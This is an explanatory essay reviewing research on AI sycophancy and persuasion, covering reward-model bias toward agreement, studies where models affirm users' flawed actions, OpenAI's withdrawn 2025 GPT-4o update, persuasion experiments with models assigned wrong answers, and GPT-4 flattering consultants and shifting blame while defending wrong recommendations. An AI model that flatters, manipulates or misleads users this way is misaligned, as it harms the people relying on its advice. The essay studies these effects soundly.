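Developers still use learned reward models, though usually with precautions. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, ends with reinforcement learning against such a model and subtracts a length penalty from the reward. Its developers considered training on a set of broad, complex instructions, but chose a different set because the reward model had difficulty evaluating them consistently. This is a sensible way to avoid rewarding noise, but it excludes some of the requests that most resemble requests for strategic advice.

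The size of the effect in the most capable models is unknown. Most of the experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and the largest model, used in a check by Williams and colleagues, had 27 billion. A stronger model knows more, so it can win approval by being right more often, but it may also be better at defending a mistake. Chandna and colleagues could fix the problem in their experiment by giving the reward model the story, but a developer who trains a model to write memos on whether to delay a release has no comparable text to provide.

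## What does an agreeable AI do to advice that has no agreed right answer?

Anyone can look up the mistake when a model agrees that Nice is the capital of France, but a model can also take the user's side on questions with no answer to look up, such as whether a manager was right to fire her deputy by email or whether a director's plan to release on schedule is sound. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy, meaning that a model affirms a user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with the user. For example, when a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the model may reply that they did what was right for them, which is probably what the user hoped to hear.

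### Standards without an answer key

Researchers who want to score such replies need a substitute for ground truth, most commonly human consensus. They take questions that people have already answered and measure how much more often a model approves than they did. This shows how far the model is from the norms of the people who answered, but those people may have been wrong or unusually harsh.

When there is no right answer to check against, researchers can also test whether an AI's advice stays consistent when the work or plan is the same but the user's stated opinion of it is reversed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and included a remark such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument" in the request. The comments were more favourable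 when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and harsher when the user claimed to dislike it.

A reversal test can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose an AI recommends release to 80% of the directors who say they favour it and to 30% of those who say they favour delay. If release is the correct choice, the AI misadvises 20% of its supporters and 70% of its opponents, or 45% on average for groups of equal size. If delay is correct, the average is 55%. More generally, when the two shares are a and b,

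average error rate ≥ (a − b)/2,

because the error rate is either (a + b)/2 or one minus that, and neither can fall below half the gap. Here the AI must be wrong at least 25% of the time. The bound assumes that the same recommendation is correct for everyone, which fails if a director's opinion carries information that the AI lacks, or if the question turns on what the director values. Passing the test also proves little. An AI that recommends release to everybody has a gap of zero and may be wrong every time.

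In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) use an AI grader that judges the user's claim before the model's reply. The grader labels the claim as, for example, valid, refuted, unsupported, contested or a matter of values, and counts agreement against the model only if the claim called for correction or qualification. It matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples. This method avoids penalising a model for agreeing with someone who is right, but it leaves the grader with the difficult task of deciding how much resistance a contested claim deserves.

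### Eleven models and a disputed 49

Cheng and colleagues used human consensus to test eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several open models, on three sets of questions. They counted only the replies that explicitly took a side, and measured the share that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Questions | Human answers that endorse | Model answers that endorse (average) |
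|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors readers found at fault | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| 6,560 statements of harmful actions | No comparison | 47% |

The headline result is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". Fortune (2026) repeated the figure as a percentage, while The Decoder described the gap in percentage points, which is what the data support. On the general questions, humans affirmed users 39% of the time and models about 87%, a gap the paper gives as 48 points. A rate 49% higher than 39% would be only 58%. Stanford University (2026), in its press release, applies the 49 to the general questions and Reddit posts together, which fits the average of their gaps, 48 and 51 points. A percentage increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts because the human rate there is zero.

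The large gap comes from less criticism as well as more praise. An earlier version of the paper under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), also counts the replies that the measure leaves out because they were neutral or endorsed the user only implicitly. These were more than half of every model's replies to the general questions and about two thirds of the human replies. As a share of all replies, the models explicitly endorsed the user about twice as often as humans did (about 25% against 12%), but explicitly disapproved only about a sixth as often (about 3% against 19%). For someone who wants advice on a plan, the lack of criticism is probably more harmful than the extra praise.

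The Reddit posts come from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The top-voted reply explained that the park had no bins because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up commendable. The 51% is weaker evidence than it looks, because models had to choose between two verdicts and a model that guessed would have cleared half of the writers. To separate a bias towards the user from poor judgement, one also needs to know how often models condemn people whom readers had cleared. When Cheng and colleagues let the models answer freely, the average was 56%. The human rate is zero because the researchers chose only posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong, and a fresh group of readers would surely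 have cleared some of them. The researchers report that their results hold up when they use crowdworkers' judgements instead.

### What agreement does to the person who asked

In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues compared AI replies that affirmed the user with replies that criticised them. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had found at fault, such as a man who announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. One of these also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of the affirming reply on seven-point scales (0 to 7 for trust).

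| Outcome | Imagined, tone varied | Imagined, source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore gave better ratings to advice that made them surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. Participants thought less of replies they believed an AI had written, but those replies affected their judgement of the conflict about as much as replies they believed a person had written.

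The experiments do not show how far an agreeable AI moves people from the view they would have held without it. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" in one condition and as the opposite in the other, so neither verdict depended on the merits of the case. Some of the difference between the conditions, possibly most of it, could come from criticism that made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. It is also unclear who was right in the live conversations, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts. Still, people gave better ratings to the version that sided with them, even though both verdicts were set before GPT-4o received the story. That result matters most for judging advice,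 and it doesn't depend on having a neutral condition or knowing who was right.

Participants also had trouble recognising the AI's slant. In written reflections, 7% of those who talked to the affirming version and 8% of those who talked to the critical one described the AI, without being asked, as objective or unbiased.

### Where the tendency comes from

Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in the data that developers use to train reward models. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each of 15,000 pairs collected by Anthropic differed on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of approval, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. When the researchers used the reward model behind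 Claude 2 to select answers, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The same reward model picked more truthful answers when the user in the prompt explicitly asked for the truth, so it contained information about truth that its usual choices did not fully reflect.

That was in 2023, with models that are long out of date. Shapira and colleagues, whose formula for how selection amplifies a trait appeared earlier, have since measured the tilt toward agreement in public reward models, whose scores serve as a training signal. They took many factual questions in which the user expressed a mistaken belief, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scored of several answers then made agreement more common on those questions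 and less common on the rest.

They also derive the smallest correction that would prevent training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It replaces the reward r with

r − λA,

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, and λ is just large enough to cancel the tilt. A developer can apply this only to beliefs known to be false. Nobody can say whether a director's release plan belongs in that group, and a penalty on all agreement would also discourage a model from endorsing good plans.

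Bhattacharjee and colleagues question how much of the problem comes from human raters. In three human preference datasets, they compared how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer with how often it was less agreeable. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
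| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is deserved because the claims are true, but a reward model may still learn from it to favour agreement in general. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. These voters judge answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that such raters would reward sycophancy more than independent raters would, because they share any misconception in the question. The Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries, shows that developers can collect preferences with almost no tilt towards agreement.

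AI judges can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with marking schemes that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. The effect was modest, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

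### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's two accounts of its withdrawn update describe several of these causes at work in a product that 500 million people used each week. The first, shorter account calls the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, dated 2 May, adds that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added the reward for users' clicks and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

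None of the checks before release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on harm by malicious users, and a model that agrees too readily with a well-meaning person would pass them. The trial with real users recorded ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which all measure approval. A more agreeable model should do well on these measures, as the affirming version did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so the trial could not reveal the fault and was likely to make it look like an improvement.

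OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage before restoring the previous version. It cited concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, and noted that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before.

The company then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking launches over a model's behaviour even when users like the model. These changes add evidence other than user approval. Its plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is less convincing for advice that is hard to check, because a user who never learns that the advice was bad may stay satisfied for years. Participants who had received affirmation were also more willing to come back.

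### Business, research and the newest models

Most of this evidence concerns personal conflicts, and it is unclear how well it applies to a company's strategy or a research plan. Sharma and colleagues' result on arguments comes closest, since researchers who ask for comments on a draft usually reveal that they wrote it. Business users might be less attached to a plan than to their own good character, and so less pleased by praise. They might also have more at stake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, but in Anthropic's data it fell from 12.5 to 2.9, so it is unclear whether higher stakes strengthen or weaken the preference.

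Their measurements of personalisation are more directly relevant to an assistant that a company uses every day. They gave 14 models the same 3,298 messages, each written to elicit agreement with a particular invented user. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different user also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly, so longer input alone does not explain the increase. An AI with access to each director's views is in the position of Prendergast's yes men, who knew their boss's opinion before they reported. It could also tell two directors with opposite views, in separate conversations, that each has the better case, which would make both more confident going into the meeting.

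Newer models have improved in some areas but not others. The counts in the 2025 version of Cheng and colleagues imply that GPT-4o explicitly endorsed about 15% of statements describing harmful actions, while GPT-5 endorsed about 4%. On general requests for advice, however, explicit endorsement rose from 19% to 39% of all replies. Developers may find it easier to teach a model to withhold approval from forgery or revenge than from an ordinary but flawed plan. These tests ended in August 2025, and both models have since had several successors.

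### When support is the right advice

A defender of agreeable AI can argue that good advisers often agree, because many plans are sound and a person who has already made an irreversible choice may need encouragement more than a list of its faults. The human standard models are compared with is also questionable, since much of it consists of top-voted Reddit comments, one of which told a person seeking advice, "You're not just selfish. You're deluded." A model that endorses more often than such commenters might be the better adviser. It also gets only one side of a conflict, which is a reason to be slow to condemn.

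These points are reasons not to treat 39% as the right rate of endorsement, and Cheng and colleagues say they do not mean to define ideal behaviour. But the points do not explain why comments on an unchanged argument should become more favourable when the user claims to like it. In the experiment that varied tone, warmth had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but the verdict had a large effect. An adviser can therefore be gentle with the director who favours release and still tell her that the tests do not support it. Training may make this harder, since Ibrahim and colleagues (cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues) found that teaching models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

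An adviser who has heard only one side has reason to ask about the other, but the affirming version of GPT-4o raised the other person's point of view in fewer than one in ten of its messages.

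## Are AI systems more persuasive when they are right?

An AI adviser can change the mind of a director who disagrees with it. If it can do so far more easily when it is right, her reaction to its advice is useful evidence of whether the advice is correct, even if she checks nothing. Suppose half of a model's recommendations are correct and a board accepts 80% of the correct ones. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong ones, then 80% of the advice it accepts is correct. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones, only 53% is correct.

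Researchers usually measure this by assigning an AI model a side to argue and counting how often it persuades people. This tests how much arguing for the correct side helps a given persuader, but the correlation r in the model of sixteen memos also depends on how advisers differ from one another.

### A quiz with an unreliable partner

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted about each question with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for persuading them. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that the partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. In one chat, Claude denied that Charles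 Darwin had sailed on the Beagle and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the quiz's forecasting questions with questions on finance and conspiracy theories.

| Partner | Accuracy without a partner | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
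| Paid person | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Both models lowered accuracy by more percentage points when they argued for wrong answers than they raised it when they argued for right ones. But most people would have answered correctly without them, so there were more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Claude corrected a net 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled 22% of those that would have been right. The figures are 34% and 23% for DeepSeek, and 26% and 11% for the paid persuaders. By this measure, all three were more persuasive when they argued for right answers, though the difference was smallest for DeepSeek.

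This advantage may come more from what the quiz takers already knew than from the arguments they read. Someone who remembers that Darwin sailed on the Beagle has a reason to resist an argument for a different ship, but someone who guessed wrong has little reason to reject the correct answer. A board deciding between delay and release has much less such knowledge.

Even with this advantage, models that were right only half the time did not improve people's scores. People with Claude as a partner averaged about 69% on the quiz, slightly less than people without a partner. People with DeepSeek averaged about 71%, compared with 75% without it. For people to score as well with a partner as without one, Claude would have had to argue for the right answer about 55% of the time, and DeepSeek about 68%.

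Quiz takers followed Claude more often than they followed the paid human persuaders, whether it argued for the right or the wrong answer. They followed DeepSeek significantly more often than the humans only when it argued for the wrong answer. The DeepSeek result is less certain because the follow-up had no human persuaders of its own, so Liu and colleagues used those from the first experiment. On the questions used for this comparison, people had also followed the human persuaders to the right answer about 90% of the time, which left DeepSeek little room to do better.

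Both models lost influence as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than a human persuader, but this lead shrank by about one point per question. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, where the rate of following it fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points over the quiz. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. People followed Claude 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% afterwards.

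People seem to have used the questions they could judge to decide how far to trust the model on the others. A board could do the same with the parts of a memo its members understand. But this would not expose an adviser who is reliable only on what the directors can check, and selection for approval tends to produce such advisers.

### What listeners already believe

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports more direct evidence that the advantage of arguing for the truth depends on the listener. It analysed 677 trials in which a language model argued against a participant's first answer. The models succeeded 81% of the time when they argued for the truth, and less often when they did not. The estimated advantage of arguing for the truth was only about 1 percentage point for participants who had been 50% confident, but about 17 points for those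 who had been 90% confident. Other analyses of the same experiments gave mixed results.

With either gap, approval would not be strong evidence that the advice is correct. If half of a model's recommendations are correct, and people accept 81% of the correct ones and 64% of the incorrect ones (a gap of 17 points), then 56% of the advice they accept is correct. With a gap of 1 point, barely more than 50% is correct. Directors who could go either way on a release are closer to the 1-point case.

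Concessions may also partly explain why models are more persuasive when they are right. In the same experiments, models conceded much more often when they had to defend the false answer, and those that conceded usually failed to persuade. A model that mistakenly rated its own recommendation as correct would not have this reason to concede.

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether the truth is more persuasive, because many believers have already rejected the evidence against them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) told models either to promote such theories or to argue against them. On average, the models changed beliefs about as much in either direction, but arguing against a theory more often produced very large changes. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, arguing against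 a theory also had about three times as much effect on what people were willing to write and post on social media. People may apply a higher standard to what they say in public than to what they privately believe. If so, a director who must defend a decision under their own name might be harder to mislead.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own earlier answers, but that their arguments against those positions tended to get higher quality ratings in side-by-side comparisons. This is only indirect evidence about truth, because a model's beliefs can be wrong. Still, it suggests that rewarding models for well-made arguments could favour conclusions they would not have reached themselves.

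### More claims, whether or not they are accurate

Political opinions often have no right answer, but people can check the facts offered in support of them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the opinions of 76,977 adults in the UK on 707 political issues. An AI system with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. It judged 81% of them accurate, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

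The number of checkable claims was the best predictor of how persuasive a model was. Models moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale when told to focus on facts and evidence, and by 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point on average. Using ten times as much computation in initial training added about 1.6 points.

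Later training could matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Telling the newer version to use facts sounds like a sensible precaution, but it made the model less accurate. It got 62% of its claims right with those instructions and 78% with others.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested a process similar to the board's choice among sixteen memos. They trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a listener's mind, then used it to choose among at least twelve possible replies at each turn. In two open models, this increased the effect on opinion by 2.3 points and slightly reduced accuracy, with the share of accurate claims falling by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did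 not make them significantly more persuasive.

Accuracy fell further when several methods were combined. In the most persuasive conversations, models made about 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A listener in those conversations therefore received six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, along with a much larger number of accurate ones.

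Inaccurate claims might themselves have made the models more persuasive, or they might have been a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the conditions in the experiments gives stronger evidence. For a given total number of claims, the models were not more persuasive when more of the claims were inaccurate, though listeners did not seem to penalise the inaccuracy either.

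### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with much more skilled people. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before a second attempt, they could use a coaching tool to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows effects on agreement with a policy, measured on a 100-point scale and compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

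| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21 pence. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a board that votes on the day it reads a memo would decide before the effect fades.

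The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI used fewer emphatic words, such as "completely", than its human opponents did, so emphatic language can't explain its lead. But in the quiz experiments, such words seemed to account for a small part of Claude's advantage.

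Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People who heard more inaccurate claims were as likely to feel they had learned a lot as people who heard more accurate ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The number of claims was not varied on its own, so these results don't prove that more claims cause more persuasion. But they suggest that a listener's feeling of having learned something is weak evidence that the information was true.

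### Do explanations make false answers more believable?

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* tested whether an AI's explanations help people notice when its answers are wrong. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate whether statements were true on a scale from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise their ratings. Some people saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a model that is now very old. Some of the verdicts and explanations were deliberately wrong.

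Explanations made wrong AI verdicts on news headlines more convincing rather than helping people spot the errors. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or more than 40% in both cases.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be because honest explanations often support what a reader already believes, which leaves little room for the rating to change, while deceptive ones often contradict it. The result therefore does not necessarily show that lies make better arguments.

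Invalid logic made some deceptive explanations less persuasive. The researchers called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right. Suppose a headline says that a city has banned diesel cars. "This is true because the city's air is polluted" would be invalid, since a polluted city might not have banned them. "This is true because the ban took effect in May" would be valid even if there were no ban. For false headlines, people gave ratings 0.35 points lower when a deceptive explanation was invalid, roughly cancelling what an explanation added. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

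Checking a memo's logic won't reveal an invented premise, and feeling well informed may not help either. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines that came with deceptive explanations. But they rated themselves after reading the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

### From quizzes and politics to strategy

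Being right added most to an adviser's persuasiveness when people already knew something about the question, dealt with the same adviser repeatedly, or could see that an argument didn't follow. It added little when people were undecided, and people were poor at telling accurate supporting facts from inaccurate ones. Advice on whether to release a model is more like these last two cases, but it differs from quizzes and political conversations in ways that could make being right either more or less of an advantage.

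A quiz question has a known answer that the persuader can look up, and a well-known fact often supports that answer. Even the forecasting questions in Liu and colleagues' first experiment, such as whether a share price would rise by a given day, had answers that would soon be known, which is rarely true of strategic questions.

Political opinions are closer to strategy because people have to weigh many considerations, but they also depend heavily on values, so nobody can score a 10-point move towards a tax rise as a mistake. Checking the accuracy of the supporting claims only partly solves this, because it would miss paltering, which misleads using only true statements. Survey participants also had little reason to resist, since changing their opinion had no consequences for them. Directors have more at stake and can take days to consult colleagues or find the strongest case against a memo,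 which probably gives the truth more of an advantage than a 14-minute chat does.

In most of the experiments, the persuaders were also told which side to argue, whereas bad strategic advice often comes from an adviser who is mistaken. A safety rule that blocks instructions to deceive would not stop such an adviser, because it was given no such instruction. A model that misread the tests and recommended release could make the same confident case as one that read them correctly.

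## What happens when professionals use AI advice they cannot easily verify?

Professionals who use AI at work are better placed to resist bad advice than most participants in persuasion experiments. They have trained for the task, nobody has instructed the model to mislead them, and they can question its answer or look for more evidence before they sign a memo.

### Better memos with more wrong answers

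*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) tested how far this protects them by giving tasks to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it. The "frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary between what a model does well and what it does badly, and the researchers chose tasks on both sides of it.

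For the task outside the frontier, consultants wrote a memo to the head of a fictional clothing company, recommending which of its brands to invest in. They had financial data and comments from interviews. The right choice depended on interview details that changed what the figures seemed to show, and GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion.

About 84% of the consultants without AI chose the right brand. According to MIT Sloan, the share was 13 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4 and 24 points lower among those who also had the overview, an average drop of about 19 points. The overview did not help and may have hurt, but with roughly 120 consultants in each group, the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be chance.

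Human graders also scored the quality of the recommendations, separately from whether they named the right brand. Consultants with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, even when they recommended the wrong brand.

The memos written with GPT-4 were rated higher but gave the wrong recommendation about 35% of the time, compared with 16% for the other memos. A client who judged the two sets by how good they seemed would have preferred the less accurate one, with no drop in readability as a warning. In the model of sixteen memos, persuasiveness and quality are negatively correlated, at least when the memos come from both groups. Among memos written with the same tools, the better-looking ones may still have been right more often.

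Graders scored quality and correctness separately, so the ratings do not show how many real clients would have accepted a wrong memo. A client who knew the company might have remembered what people said in the interviews. GPT-4 is also long outdated, and a current model might well solve the case. The experiment is of historical interest because it was designed around a strategic question with a known correct answer, which consultants' clients almost never have.

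The experiment's more famous result also lacks a ground truth. On 18 tasks within the AI's capabilities, which involved developing and marketing a new product, consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work rated more than 40% higher in quality. The quality ratings were graders' opinions of creative and persuasive work that had no right answer. They may well reflect a real improvement. But on the one task where the researchers could compare ratings with correctness, AI raised the ratings and lowered correctness, so the 40% figure is stronger evidence that the work looked better than that the consultants' judgement improved.

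### Consultants who questioned the model

Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a follow-up study by Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues, suggests that more active users were not safe either, so this may be only part of the explanation.

Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that researchers followed 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output while choosing among clothing brands. The consultants asked for clarification, demanded justification or pointed out inconsistencies. The researchers logged every exchange, 4,339 prompts in all, and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies by Aristotle's categories of credibility (ethos), logic (logos) and emotion (pathos).

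GPT-4's replies escalated in three stages. It first defended its recommendation more intensely, adding many statistics and other supporting information. When a consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and assured them of its effort and openness, but kept its conclusion. If the questions continued, it used a wider mix of tactics, and the conversation began to resemble a sales pitch.

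To establish credibility, the model played down its errors, showed its calculations or shifted the blame. In one case it apologised for the confusion but said the user had not supplied any financial data. Its appeals to logic included precise-looking figures and comparisons that reframed the case in favour of its original choice. Its emotional appeals included repeating the consultant's own language, saying "we", and offering reassurance such as "You are correct in your assessment". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and convince them to override their expert judgement. In the persuasion experiments, too, more claims were associated with a larger effect.

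Accounts of the study differ on its size. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants, the same number who had GPT-4 for the clothing task in the original experiment. The 72 are therefore probably those in that group who tried to validate its output. The number of prompts supports this reading, since it averages 18 per person for 244 consultants but an implausible 60 for 72. If so, about seven in ten consultants never seriously challenged the model, and the two explanations could be true of different people.

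GPT-4 kept its recommendation when consultants questioned it, which seems to contradict the experiments in which AI systems gave up right answers as soon as a user casually named another one. The difference may be whether the user supplied an alternative. A consultant who asks "Are you sure about these margins?" expresses doubt without naming another brand for the model to agree with. Its replies praised the consultants and accepted their individual points but left the recommendation unchanged. An AI may therefore keep its recommendation when a director asks whether it is sure and change it when the director says the answer should be delay, without either response depending much on the evidence.

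The researchers' interpretation warrants caution. A good adviser who is right will also respond to a challenge with more evidence, and many competent presentations would look manipulative if judged by a list of rhetorical tactics. The behaviour is a fault only to the extent that the model defends wrong recommendations as firmly as right ones. The consultants who chose to challenge GPT-4 may also have differed from those who did not. One of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, attributes the behaviour to a design that favours adoption and "stickiness", but researchers cannot tell from conversation logs what in a model's training caused its replies.

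Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that language models simply imitate how people respond when asked to validate an answer. He also says that a business student might defend a different view against a professor in the same way, and he doubts that the case has a correct answer. But about 84% of the consultants who worked without AI chose the same brand, which would be very unlikely if the materials had left the choice open.

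### Doctors who improved on poor advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that had a better outcome. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, must repeatedly decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The experiment studied an AI system that finds similar patients in hospital records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them.

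The first test used the records of 6,928 patients whose data were not used in training. Overall, the system's recommendations were associated with outcomes 2.97 points better than the original doctors' decisions, on a scale that combined survival with changes in the severity of illness (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). But the estimate was 2.98 points worse than the doctors for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and 1.43 points worse for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, but in both groups the system's advantage was significantly smaller than for other patients. The overall average alone would not have shown that the advice was least reliable in the difficult cases, where doctors most want help and can least easily judge it.

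The experiment used six such cases. In late 2025, 228 critical care physicians in the United States each chose treatments for four to six of them, from 14 to 16 options per case. A panel of five specialists, who did not see the AI's advice, had rated every option beforehand, and an option counted as optimal if it had the panel's highest rating. This standard avoids outcome bias because the specialists judged the decision rather than how the patient fared.

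Each doctor received one of three kinds of advice on all but one case.

| Advice | Doctors' choices that were optimal | Expected share if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | No comparison |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself, and significantly better than doctors who saw options to avoid. But no group that received advice differed significantly from doctors without advice. The single-recommendation group came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.077). Weak advice did not measurably harm these doctors' decisions, but the experiment leaves open whether it improved them.

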